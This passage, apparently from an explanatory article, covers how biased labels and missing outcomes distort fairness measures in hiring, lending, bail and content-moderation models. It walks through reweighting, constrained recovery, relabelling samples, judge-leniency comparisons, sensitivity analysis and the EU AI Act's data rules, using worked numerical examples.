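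Others want more evidence before anyone enforces equal rates. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, notes that many legal and professional frameworks use statistical parity because it requires no true labels, and urges developers to check for differences in base rates before relying on it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that if one group really has better prospects, equal outcomes may require preferring individuals from the other, which violates equal treatment. Some differences are real. Hertweck and colleagues mention genetic diseases that are more common in populations descended from a few founders. A clinic that assumed equal rates of such a disease would misdirect its screening.

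But Bargh's check is of limited help when the labels are in doubt, because a developer can look up only the recorded base rates, which the assessors may have gotten wrong.

Fleisher takes a position between the two sides in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. He argues that violating a fairness measure is evidence of bias but not proof, and that how much it shows depends on what people already know about the case. Suppose a recorded gap is twice as likely if assessors are prejudiced as if they are not. Someone who had put the chance of prejudice at 20% should raise it to 33% on seeing the gap, while someone with good reason to start at 60% should raise it to 75%.

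This approach needs no universal default, because background knowledge can justify more suspicion of some records than of others. For example, it gives more reason to suspect records of drug arrests than records of arrests for violence. The approach can also be combined with the precautionary rule. A 33% chance that doctors overlooked 50 identifiable patients would be ample reason to scan them. A 33% chance that assessors misjudged the school's applicants would not justify hiring them untested if a bad hire is as harmful as an overlooked candidate, but it could well justify giving them a trial.

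## Using the assumption to correct a model or its data

An equality assumption implies how many qualified people the records missed, but not which ones. To build a model from it, a developer therefore needs a second assumption about how the mistakes arose.

Suppose again that half of each group is qualified and that assessors overlook 40% of the qualified applicants in group B. This time their errors are random instead of confined to one school, and the files show only whether an applicant has a degree.

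| | A, degree | A, no degree | B, degree | B, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Truly qualified | 400 | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Recorded as qualified | 400 | 100 | 240 | 60 |

A model trained on these records estimates that 48% of B's degree holders are qualified. If it accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, it accepts every degree holder in A and nobody in B.

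The developer can correct this by assuming that the groups are equal, that A's records are right and that the errors in B are random. If the groups are equal, B has 500 qualified people, but the records show only 300, so they miss 40% of them. If the errors are random, every recorded share in B is 60% of the true one. Dividing the recorded shares of 48% and 12% by 0.6 gives the true shares, 80% and 20%.

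### Reweighting the training records

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, propose changing how much each record counts in training while keeping its label. They assume that the true labels satisfy a chosen fairness measure, such as statistical parity, and that a biased labeller distorted them. They also assume that the labeller tried to be accurate, so the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as a given amount of unfairness allows. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

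For statistical parity, this assumption leads to a simple formula. Within a group, everyone's odds of a positive label are off by the same factor:

true odds = w × recorded odds, where w = exp(λ)

To undo the distortion, a developer gives each positive record in the group a weight of w/(1 + w) and each negative record a weight of 1/(1 + w). The coefficient λ is unknown, so the method searches for it:

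1. Set λ to 0, which weights all records equally, and train a model.
2. Subtract the overall rate of positive predictions from the group's rate.
3. Multiply this gap by a step size and subtract the result from λ.
4. Recalculate the weights, retrain the model and return to step 2.

Jiang and Nachum used a step size of 1 and repeated the loop 100 times. In the hiring example, the first model's predictions average 30% in B and 40% overall, a gap of −0.10. The coefficient rises to 0.10, and the weights in B become 0.525 for positive records and 0.475 for negative ones. The gap closes when w reaches about 2.8 and the weights are 0.74 and 0.26. The model then predicts 72% for B's degree holders and 28% for B's other applicants.

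Those estimates have the right average but are not the true 80% and 20%, because the method assumes a labeller who multiplies odds, whereas assessors who overlook people at random multiply probabilities. A firm with a cut-off of 50% would still make the right decisions, but one with a cut-off of 75% would accept A's degree holders and reject B's. The method is meant for wrong labels, but its formula has the same form as the one for selection bias.

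Jiang and Nachum prove that, with the correct weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, except that some kinds of applicant count for more than others. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible model will approach the true probabilities as the data grow. Both results require the correct λ, but the loop searches for the λ that makes predictions equal across groups, which is correct only if the groups really are equal.

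The developer also decides whose records to correct. If the loop adjusts only B's records, B's average prediction rises to A's 50%. If it adjusts both groups' records, both averages become about 41%, as though the assessors had been too generous to A. Jiang and Nachum's experiment on census records adjusted both sexes and both of the racial groups it covered.

The method cannot correct the original hiring example, in which every applicant from one school had a negative label. Their recorded odds of a positive label are zero, and multiplying zero by any w gives zero. A version for equal opportunity also fails, because it compares true positive rates on the recorded labels. The copying model's rates are already 100% in both groups, so the weights never change.

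In one test, the researchers relabelled a random 20% of the MNIST training images as the digit 2. Their method raised accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 88.2% to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on correct labels. But they gave the method the correct proportion of 2s, 10%. With real biased records, the developer would have to assume the equivalent figure.

### Recovering the best rule with a constraint

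Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, restrict the choice of model and leave the records unweighted. They consider three possible kinds of error in group B's training records: some truly positive people are missing, some are labeled negative, or both happen and some truly negative people are missing too. In each case the errors are random among people with the same true label.

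The developer then considers only models that satisfy equal opportunity on the biased records and picks the one with the fewest errors on those records. The hiring example shows why this can work.

| Rule | Recorded true positive rate, A | Recorded true positive rate, B | Errors on the records | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept degree holders in A, nobody in B | 80% | 0% | 500 | 700 |
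| Accept degree holders in both groups | 80% | 80% | 520 | 400 |
| Reject everyone | 0% | 0% | 800 | 1,000 |
| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The first rule has the fewest recorded errors, but the constraint excludes it. Rejecting B's degree holders would require rejecting A's as well, which would add many errors on correct records. The second rule is therefore the best one the constraint allows, and it is also the best on the true labels.

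Blum and Stangl prove that this happens under certain conditions. The best rule must accept the same share of each group and be wrong equally often in each, with its errors spread evenly, so the true base rates are equal. Let b be group B's share of the population, e the best rule's error rate and m the miss rate. As before, let k₁ and k₀ be the shares of B's truly positive and truly negative people who appear in the data. Two inequalities must hold:

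(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)(1 − 2m)k₁ − e·k₀] > 0

(1 − b)(1 − 2e) + b[(1 − e)k₀ − e(1 − 2m)k₁] > 0

If the first inequality fails, rejecting everyone has fewer recorded errors than the best rule, and if the second fails, accepting everyone does. In the hiring example, b is 0.5, e is 0.2, m is 0.4 and nobody is missing from the data, so the left-hand sides are 0.28 and 0.68. When B is at most a third of the population and e is below 25%, both inequalities hold however severe the bias, as long as some positive records from B remain. The proof assumes unlimited data.

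Equalized odds, a closely related constraint, can fail. Label bias again raises B's recorded false positive rate to 37%, compared with 20% in A, so a developer who enforced equalized odds would discard the best rule. Blum and Stangl also reject statistical parity for all three kinds of bias. They are right when positive people are missing from the data, but their rejection is too strong when only the labels are wrong, because accepting degree holders selects 50% of each group both in the records and in reality.

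They also study a simpler kind of reweighting, which gives B's positive records more weight until the share of positives in B matches that in A. This corrects either kind of bias alone but can fail when both are present. In their example, a quarter of each group is qualified. Assessors mislabel half of B's qualified people, and two thirds of its unqualified people never enter the data. The recorded base rate in B is still a quarter, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of B's qualified people are recorded as negative, so the correct rule makes as many errors on the recorded data as rejecting all of B.

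### Where recovery breaks down

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. A weaker predictor can violate them. If 60% of degree holders and 40% of other applicants in each group were qualified, and the miss rate in B were still 40%, accepting degree holders would produce 840 recorded errors and rejecting everyone only 800, so the constraint would lead the firm to hire nobody.

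Repeated bias can have the same effect. Suppose that, in the original degree example, each new round of assessment wrongly rejects 40% of the people in B who still have positive records. The constraint recovers the best rule after one or two rounds, but after three, rejecting everyone produces fewer recorded errors than the best rule does.

Exact recovery also depends on nobody scoring close to the cut-off. In the hiring example, nobody has close to a 50% chance of being qualified, so a modest error in the cut-off changes no decisions. When scores vary continuously, some people are always near the cut-off. This is why the firm in Liao and Naghizadeh's model can satisfy equal opportunity on the true labels and still set its cut-offs too high for both groups. Sharma and Deshpande extend the recovery result to any distribution of scores by letting the model make no prediction in uncertain cases.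 The guarantee then covers only the people for whom the model makes a prediction, and it holds only if the best model of this kind treats the groups equally.

A fairness constraint can keep a model from excluding a group even when it doesn't fully correct for the bias. Liao and Naghizadeh lowered black borrowers' repayment rates in a set of credit score data to imitate label bias. Without a constraint, the most profitable rule on the biased data excluded black borrowers entirely, even when the bias was fairly small. All the constraints they tried prevented this.

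Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, tested commonly used fairness methods by adding bias to the training data in 110 settings and leaving the test data unchanged. Many of the methods became much less fair or less accurate as the bias grew, and ordinary logistic regression was often fairer than they were. Jiang and Nachum's method was among the few that stayed stable, along with an older form of reweighting and a method that randomises between several models.

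Stability here means that a method's error rate and unfairness changed little as the bias varied. The researchers measured both on the original test records, which in the COMPAS data are records of arrests. They also prove a loose bound on the error of the older reweighting method when people are missing. Even with unlimited data and equal numbers of positive and negative people in both groups, the bound is 16 times the lowest possible error. If the best model is wrong 5% of the time, the bound is 80%.

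### Matching the fairness measure to the bias

Favier and colleagues ask more generally when enforcing a fairness measure on biased records leads towards the fair model. They combine two kinds of bias with two versions of equality: equal true base rates across groups, and equal true chances of a positive label for people with the same features.

| What is truly equal | Bias | Pattern the records must show | What enforcing equality on the records does |
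|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | Wrong labels | Both groups could have had the same true base rate | Equal acceptance rates are a correct target |
| Base rates | Missing people | None, since any records fit | Equal acceptance rates can be the wrong target |
| Chances given features | Wrong labels | One group's recorded rates are a linear function of the other's | Leaving group out may help |
| Chances given features | Missing people | One group's recorded odds are a constant multiple of the other's | Leaving group out may help |

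The top two rows show why the same remedy works in one dataset and fails in another. As in the earlier examples, wrong labels don't change a fair model's acceptance rates, but when people are missing from the data, even a fair model can have a gap in acceptance rates that a developer should not close.

Even if equal acceptance rates are the correct target, achieving them isn't enough to identify the fair model, because a model that guesses at random also has equal acceptance rates. A model that isn't given group membership can still learn the assessors' errors from other data, such as a college that only members of B attend.

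The older reweighting method in Sharma and colleagues' study weights the records so that group and label are independent. Favier and colleagues show that this exactly reverses a particular form of selection bias. But in their own experiment, the method corrected selection bias poorly when they combined it with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and they could not explain why.

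They also point out that their corrections preserve the order of people's scores within each group. Correcting the scores is therefore equivalent to using a different cut-off for each group. The correction can admit more people from B, but it cannot move an overlooked applicant from B ahead of another whom the model ranks higher.

### Testing the assumptions together

Records cannot test equality by itself, but they can sometimes refute equality combined with a model of the errors. Suppose assessors overlook the same share m of B's qualified applicants whatever their features. Even a subgroup in which everyone is qualified would then have a recorded positive rate of only 1 − m. No subgroup can exceed that, so:

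true base rate of B ≤ recorded base rate of B / highest recorded rate in any subgroup of B

This is part of a theorem by Favier and colleagues, who used the same reasoning to rule out equal base rates in their example of men and women with different degrees. The bound still holds if assessors also pass some unqualified people at random, as long as qualified people are more likely to pass.

In the hiring example, the two groups can have equal true base rates only if the miss rate is 40%, in which case no subgroup of B can have a recorded rate above 60%. If applicants from B with a professional certificate have a recorded rate of 90%, the miss rate is at most 10% and B's true base rate is at most 33%. If errors are random, mismeasurement could then explain no more than a sixth of the 20-point gap.

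The developer would have to give up the assumption of full equality or the assumption of random errors, but not necessarily both. In the original example, the assessors' mistakes all concerned one school, so some subgroups of B had recorded rates of 100% even though the groups were equal. A developer who suspects that errors cluster in this way can keep the equality assumption but needs a different correction.

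Small subgroups can give false alarms. A subgroup of ten people with an expected recorded rate of 60% will have nine or more positives about 5% of the time, so a developer who checks dozens of such subgroups will probably find at least one that does. Chance would not plausibly explain 90 positives in a subgroup of 100 people with the same expected rate.

Passing the check is weak evidence. The degree example passes with recorded rates of 48% and 12%, but if the records can be wrong in both directions, B's true base rate could be anywhere from 20% to 62.5%. That range includes both the 50% that equality requires and the 30% in the records.

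### Whether the validation is circular

A critic can object that the developer uses the same assumption to build the corrected model and to validate it. In the degree example, if the developer uses the assumed miss rate to estimate accuracy on the true labels, the corrected model scores 80% and satisfies equalized odds. But if the records had been correct, the developer would still have inferred the same miss rate, built the same model and calculated 80%, while the actual accuracy would have been 74%. The score is the same whether the assumption is true or false, so it is not evidence for the assumption.

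Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, measured a similar effect. They added biased errors to the labels of datasets they treated as correct, then applied six methods for finding and changing wrong labels. They tested each corrected model on the original labels and on test labels corrected by the same method. For three of the six methods, the test on corrected labels overstated how well the model separated positive from negative cases. When there were many errors, it also made discrimination look slightly smaller than it was for the same three methods.

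Otherwise the fairness results were close to those on the original labels, so circular testing had a limited effect on the results in these experiments. But the six methods rely on patterns in the data and do not assume that groups are equal. A correction that enforces equality would affect the fairness score more directly. The study also found that the method that came closest to the original labels restored most of them, but produced models barely fairer than those trained on the faulty labels.

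The objection shows that the corrected score is not proof, but the correction can still be useful. If the groups are equal and the errors are random, it follows arithmetically that the corrected model in the hiring example makes 300 fewer mistakes than the uncorrected one. The developer can defend these two assumptions with evidence not used in the correction, although a subgroup with a high recorded rate could still show that they are not both true.

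### What a biased test shows for a repaired model

If the repair is correct, a biased test set will usually make it look like a mistake. In the degree example, the repaired model is 74% accurate on the records and the unrepaired model 75%, but on the true labels they are 80% and 65% accurate. The repaired model also fails equalized odds on the records, where its false positive rates differ by 17 percentage points between the groups, although they are equal on the true labels.

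A developer who chooses between the two by accuracy on held-out records will therefore pick the unrepaired model. The same problem arises when a developer uses recorded accuracy to set the strength of a correction. Jiang and Nachum varied the size of their weights on the census records, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. Test error was lowest, at 14.2%, with no correction and rose to 16.5% at the strength that came closest to statistical parity, so a developer who minimized test error would not have applied the correction.

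That rise in error does not show that the repair was right. If the income records are accurate, the extra errors are real.

The developer can instead score the models under several possible miss rates. Accepting B's degree holders is more accurate than rejecting them if more than 250 of the 500 are qualified. The records show 240. If assessors overlooked a random share m of the qualified people, the true number is 240/(1 − m), which exceeds 250 once m is above 4%. Above that rate, the repaired model is more accurate, even if mismeasurement explains only about 6% of the gap between the groups. The developer can therefore justify the repair without establishing that the groups are fully equal.

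## Evidence from outside the biased data

The hiring firm in the degree example should repair its model if assessors overlook more than about 4% of group B's qualified applicants. The firm cannot tell from its records whether they do. It could assume that the groups are equal and infer a miss rate of 40%. It could also measure the rate, for instance by giving some rejected applicants a trial. A trial requires no assumption about how capacity is distributed across groups, but it costs money and has to measure the right thing.

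### A second measurement

Surveys that ask people about their own drug use do not depend on where police patrol, so researchers can use them to check arrest records. If the surveys that Fogliato and colleagues cite are accurate, police are more than twice as likely to arrest a black drug offender as a white one.

This comparison gives the ratio of black to white offenders' arrest rates but not the rates themselves, which could be 2% and 1%, or 60% and 30%. The ratio is enough to show that drug arrests are a biased label, but not to correct a model's true positive rate, because nobody can match anonymous survey answers to defendants' risk scores. That correction requires a second measurement of the people in the test set, like the diagnoses in the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues.

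A second measurement is expensive unless someone has already collected it. It also has its own errors. For example, people may conceal offences from a survey, and if one group conceals more than the other, the survey is biased too. Fogliato and colleagues suggest using research on wrongful arrests, wrongful convictions and self-reported offending to judge which label errors are realistic.

### Relabelling a sample

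A developer can check for biased labels by remeasuring a random sample of people. In the original hiring example, the assessors marked 700 applicants in group B as unqualified. Suppose the firm gives a random 100 of them a work trial and 29 turn out to be qualified. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 43% for the qualified share of all 700, or 108 to 298 people. If the 300 applicants in group B marked as qualified really are, the copying model finds between 50% and 74% of the group's qualified applicants, compared with 100% according to the held-out test.

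Trials that find no qualified applicants are also useful. The firm could claim that its model finds at least 90% of B's qualified applicants if the model missed no more than 33 of them. If it missed 34 or more, the chance that a random sample of 61 rejected applicants would include no qualified ones is less than 5%. So 61 trials without a qualified applicant would support the claim.

The sample must be random, because results from retesting only the applicants who complain may not apply to the rest. The new assessors should not know the old verdicts, since they might defer to them. With these precautions, the method can work on real data. For example, radiologists' outlines of tumours showed that a program's labels overstated an age gap by 40%.

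Bakalar and colleagues describe a version for Facebook, using the example of labellers who decide whether posts break a policy on bullying. An expert in the policy judges a subset of the same posts, and the expert's verdict counts as the true label. Bakalar and colleagues advise against comparing the labellers' error rates on posts from different groups, because most posts are easy to judge. A group that sends many birthday greetings will have a low false positive rate even if labellers are harsh on its borderline posts.

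They turn instead to signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1940s and 1950s. It treats a labeller as someone who weighs the evidence that a post breaks the policy and removes the post if the evidence exceeds a personal threshold, t. The strength of the evidence follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 for harmless posts and another with a mean of d′ for violating ones, both with a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the more easily labellers can tell the two apart. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

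false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)

false negative rate = Φ(t − d′)

The expert's verdicts supply both error rates, so a developer can solve for t and d′. With v as the share of posts that violate the policy, the labellers are acting as if one missed violation were as bad as c wrongful removals:

c = (1 − v)/v × exp(d′²/2 − t·d′)

They remove a post when its probability of breaking the policy is above 1/(1 + c). Here is an invented example:

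| | Posts from group A | Posts from group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share that violate the policy (v) | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| False negative rate | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Threshold (t) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Separation (d′) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Implied cost of a missed violation (c) | 2 | 9 |
| Probability at which labellers remove a post | 33% | 10% |

The labellers distinguish harmful from harmless posts equally well in both groups, but they need much less evidence to remove a post from group B. Equal error rates would not have ruled out a difference in treatment. If B had A's error rates but twice A's share of violating posts, labellers would remove a post from B only if its probability of being a violation were above 53%.

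The method assumes that evidence follows two bell curves, but real evidence may not. Bakalar and colleagues give the example of posts that are obviously harmful, obviously harmless or truly ambiguous, for which the method gives wrong estimates. A low d′ is also hard to interpret, because labellers may find a group's posts difficult or may not care enough to read them properly. The paper reports no results from Facebook's own data. Because the expert applies the policy as written, the method can show that labellers misapply a rule to one group, but not that the rule itself is unfair.

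### Accepting some people at random

No expert can say for certain whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. To find out, a lender has to make some of the loans it would normally refuse.

The lender with accurate records approved only applicants with savings. Suppose it has no repayment outcomes for everyone else. It picks 100 applicants without savings at random from each group, lends to them, and sees 50 in each group repay. The margin of error is again 13.6 points, so between 36% and 64% of all applicants without savings in each group would repay. Under its usual rule, the lender therefore approves 85% to 91% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 49% to 62% in group B. If it had used only the records of accepted borrowers, it would have calculated 100% for both groups.

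If each default costs £1,000 and each repaid loan earns £200, those 200 loans lose the lender £80,000. The borrowers who default also suffer. A lender can cut the cost by making fewer experimental loans and weighting each one more heavily, but each outcome then represents more people. Valdrighi and colleagues note that such weighted estimates become very unstable when the chance of acceptance is close to zero.

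Lenders have run such experiments. In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Karlan and Zinman describe a South African lender that approved a random share of the applicants it had narrowly rejected, at an annual interest rate of about 200%. They found some evidence that the loans were profitable. The experiment included only applicants just below the cut-off, so it could not show how those further below would have done.

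Random acceptance addresses missing outcomes but not wrong labels. If a firm hires at random but a prejudiced supervisor rates the new employees, the ratings will still be biased. Some decisions also should not be randomised. For example, a court cannot release people it believes to be violent just to collect better data.

### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Courts sometimes create a similar experiment by accident. When they assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, and police rearrest 6 of them before trial. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100, and police rearrest 12. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, the other 20 account for 6 of the 12 rearrests, a rate of 30%. The strict judge's records contain no outcomes for defendants like these 20.

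Neither judge releases everyone, so the researcher has to extrapolate. As the release rate rises from 60% to 80%, the share of released defendants with a new arrest rises from 10% to 15%. A straight line through those points reaches 20% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimated recorded base rate for all defendants is 20%. The researcher can repeat this for each group and compare estimates that cover detained defendants as well as released ones.

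Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, applied this approach to bail cases in New York City. They found that a machine learning algorithm that did not use race recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for black defendants with the same potential for misconduct before trial.

The comparison requires no change to anyone's decisions, but it needs many cases per judge and nearly random assignment of cases. It fails if judges specialise in different offences. It also gives wrong results if the lenient judge is stricter with some kinds of defendant, or if the true relationship is not a straight line. The outcome is still a recorded label, so to the extent that misconduct means a new arrest, unequal policing affects the result just as it affects an ordinary test.

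### How much error would overturn the verdict

Outside evidence often gives only a limit, for example that police miss no more than a fifth of offenders. Sensitivity analysis turns such a limit into a range for the fairness measure. It can also find how much label error would be needed to change the conclusion.

Suppose a risk tool has a false positive rate of 40% and a true positive rate of 70% in group A, whose records are correct. Group B has 100 members:

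| Group B | Rated low risk | Rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recorded offence | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Recorded offence | 20 | 20 | 40 |

On these records, group B's false positive rate is 20% and its true positive rate is 50%. Now suppose that h of the 60 people with no recorded offence did offend. Fogliato and colleagues derive the extremes by assuming that the tool rated all of these hidden offenders high risk, or all of them low risk. In this table:

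(12 − h)/(60 − h) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ 12/(60 − h)

20/(40 + h) ≤ true true positive rate ≤ (20 + h)/(40 + h)

Only 12 people with no recorded offence are rated high-risk, so once h exceeds 12, the lowest false positive rate stays at zero and the numerator of the last fraction stays at 32.

| Hidden offenders in B | Share of B's offenders with no record | False positive rate | True positive rate |
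|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 11% | 13% to 22% | 44% to 56% |
| 10 | 20% | 4% to 24% | 40% to 60% |
| 30 | 43% | 0% to 40% | 29% to 46% |

If police miss at most a fifth of B's offenders, the false positive rate in B is no higher than 24%, well below A's 40%. To close that gap, at least 30 of the 60 apparently innocent people would have to be offenders whom the tool had rated low risk. The gap in true positive rates cannot close, because B's rate never exceeds 62%. A developer can report these figures and let readers decide whether 30 hidden offenders is believable.

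A passing result is much easier to overturn. If group A's rates had also been 20% and 50%, the tool would have satisfied equalized odds on the records, but five hidden offenders in group B could have produced a gap of 7 percentage points.

The table also shows why errors of this kind cannot narrow both gaps at once. Hidden offenders raise B's true positive rate only if the tool flagged more than 50% of them, and B's false positive rate only if it flagged fewer than 20%. Fogliato and colleagues found the same in the COMPAS data, where the two thresholds for white defendants are 52% and 23%. If the records for black defendants are right and nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit, hidden white recidivists could not shrink both of the gaps ProPublica reported.

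Their results for calibration were far less stable. COMPAS passed a standard regression test of calibration by race. If 4% of white defendants were hidden recidivists, it might fail, depending on which defendants they were, and at 7% it would fail regardless. The Pennsylvania score failed the same test but could pass if 3% of white offenders were hidden recidivists. Above 13%, it might instead underestimate white offenders' risk.

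The range can become too wide to be useful. A common measure of a risk score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who doesn't, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. COMPAS has an AUC of about 0.69 for white defendants. With 5% hidden recidivists, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, and with 12% it could be from 0.51 to 0.84.

Further assumptions narrow the range. A researcher might assume that police are equally likely to miss any offender in a group, whatever the person's other features. But this assumption rules out the clustering by neighbourhood that makes arrest records suspect. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced Fogliato and colleagues' limits exactly with their software, and they warn that unrealistic assumptions can make a sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading.

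### When the outside measure is biased too

Every method so far relies on some better measure, and a critic can ask what makes it better. The expert may share the labellers' prejudice, and the work trial's supervisor may be biased. Checking the trial against another measure raises the same question about that measure.

But a measure can be wrong and still help. If its errors affect both groups equally, it can still reveal that the original records do not. Two faulty measures can even correct each other if their errors are independent. Suppose 500 people in group B are qualified. The firm's assessors recognise 300 of them, and a second panel recognises 400. Neither panel passes anyone who is unqualified. If the second panel's oversights have nothing to do with the first's, it will recognise 80% of the first panel's 300, which is 240. The firm can then estimate the true number without knowing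 how often either panel is wrong:

qualified people = (number the first panel passed × number the second panel passed) / number both passed

This gives 300 × 400 / 240 = 500. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then count the marked ones in a second catch.

The calculation fails when the panels overlook the same people. In each row below, the true number is 500:

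| The second panel's oversights | First panel passes | Second panel passes | Both pass | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first panel's | 300 | 400 | 240 | 500 |
| 100 people, all of whom the first panel also overlooked | 300 | 400 | 300 | 400 |
| The same 200 people | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

In the last row the panels agree completely, so the firm would conclude that its records were perfect. The panels can also share errors for reasons other than prejudice. If both find shy applicants hard to judge, they will overlook many of the same people, and the estimate will be too low.

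Two panels are also not enough if each can pass unqualified people as well as reject qualified ones. The firm would then have to estimate five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates for each panel) from only three independent figures (the shares of people passed by both panels, by only the first and by only the second). A third panel with independent errors would give the firm seven unknowns and seven independent figures, which can be enough if every panel does better than chance.

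Whether two measures share errors depends on how people collected them. A survey of drug use does not rely on police records, so it is unlikely to reproduce errors caused by where police patrol. Diagnoses and laboratory results both miss illness in patients who rarely see a doctor, so they are not fully independent.

Two biased sources can also help if their biases run in opposite directions. If the firm knows that its assessors are too harsh on group B and that the second panel is too generous, it can conclude that the true number of qualified people in group B lies between the two counts. The firm needs to know the direction of each bias, but not its size.

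So a developer can answer the regress without a perfect measure. The developer needs a measure whose likely faults differ from those of the records, and a reason to believe they differ, based on knowledge of how both were made. Adding another panel trained by the same firm from the same manual provides very little evidence.

### What the law asks of test data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to build and test "high-risk" systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, test data must suit the system's purpose, adequately represent the people the system will be used on, and have as few errors and omissions as possible. Developers must examine the data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take measures against it, and identify gaps that prevent compliance.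 They must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure.

Under that last duty, the hiring firm would have to state in writing that it uses an assessor's verdict as its measure of whether an applicant is qualified, which is close to the point of the objection to held-out testing. The Act's preamble, as published by the Future of Life Institute, adds that the labels, too, should be as free of errors as possible. Given the system's purpose, a label that marks a qualified applicant as unqualified is an error.

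But Article 10 does not explicitly require the firm to check the assumption against anything outside its own records. Under Recital 67, developers can use certified outside services to verify their data and testing, but this is optional. One could argue that a firm with no outcomes for rejected applicants has a data gap that it must address and that only new evidence can fill. The article permits that reading but does not require it. A combination of datasets can meet the article's standard, so a small relabelled sample could count alongside the main records.

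These rules do not apply yet because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to the European Commission, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The amendments kept the quality standard for test data but changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. Article 10 used to let developers of high-risk systems process information such as ethnicity for this purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaces that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI. The processing must be strictly necessary,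 and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the task. This permission removes a practical obstacle to testing for fairness. Bakalar and colleagues report that internet platforms rarely collect people's race or religion, and that Facebook could not study fairness for some groups as a result. Knowing people's groups makes a fairness test possible but does not correct errors in the labels.

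Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which lets employers use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group, but the law sets no minimum for this ratio. The copying model accepts 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so its ratio for group B would be 0.6.

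The calculation does not use labels, so the result would be 0.6 whether 300 or 500 people in group B were qualified. The auditor normally uses employers' records from past use of the tool, but may use other test data if there are too few records. New York therefore requires an outside auditor but no outside evidence about who was qualified. The European rules, once they apply, will not expressly require such evidence either.

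### Data bias profiles

The AI Act requires developers to examine their data for bias but does not say how. Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile", a short set of figures to accompany a dataset. A developer can calculate all three from the dataset itself:

- **Representation difference:** the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- **Proxy strength:** the AUC of a model that guesses people's group from their other features.
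- **Separation difference:** a sign of label bias, based on how well a model separates positive from negative people in each group.

The separation difference is the average of two gaps in AUC. The first is the AUC within group A minus the AUC within group B. The second is the AUC for A's positive members against B's negative members, minus the AUC for B's positive members against A's negative members.

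Ceccon and colleagues added known biases to their datasets to see whether the figures changed. Each figure rose with the bias it was meant to detect and stayed fairly steady under the others, except that label bias barely changed the separation difference in the COMPAS data. The profile also helped predict whether a remedy would work. In one set of income records, the other features predicted marital status almost perfectly, and removing the most predictive feature sharply reduced the model's unfairness. In a set of employment records where the other features predicted race only weakly, the same step had almost no effect.

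The researchers present the profile as a prototype. They set no threshold for how much bias is too much, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from accurate data about groups that differ.

The profile can also miss a large error. In the degree example, assessors overlook 40% of B's qualified applicants at random. The representation difference is zero because the groups are the same size. Proxy strength is 0.5, the same as guessing, because degrees are equally common in both groups. The separation difference is also zero, because two gaps in AUC cancel. A model that scores people by their degree has an AUC of 0.80 within A and 0.71 within B, which alone would look like a warning, but its AUC is 0.71 for A's positive people against B's negative ones and 0.80 for B's positive people against A's negative ones.

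Ceccon and colleagues also advise developers to seek several labels for the same outcome and to choose between them with help from people who know the field. In this example, following that advice would help more than the profile. If the firm gave work trials to 100 randomly chosen group B applicants who had degrees but were rejected by the assessors, about 62 would prove qualified.
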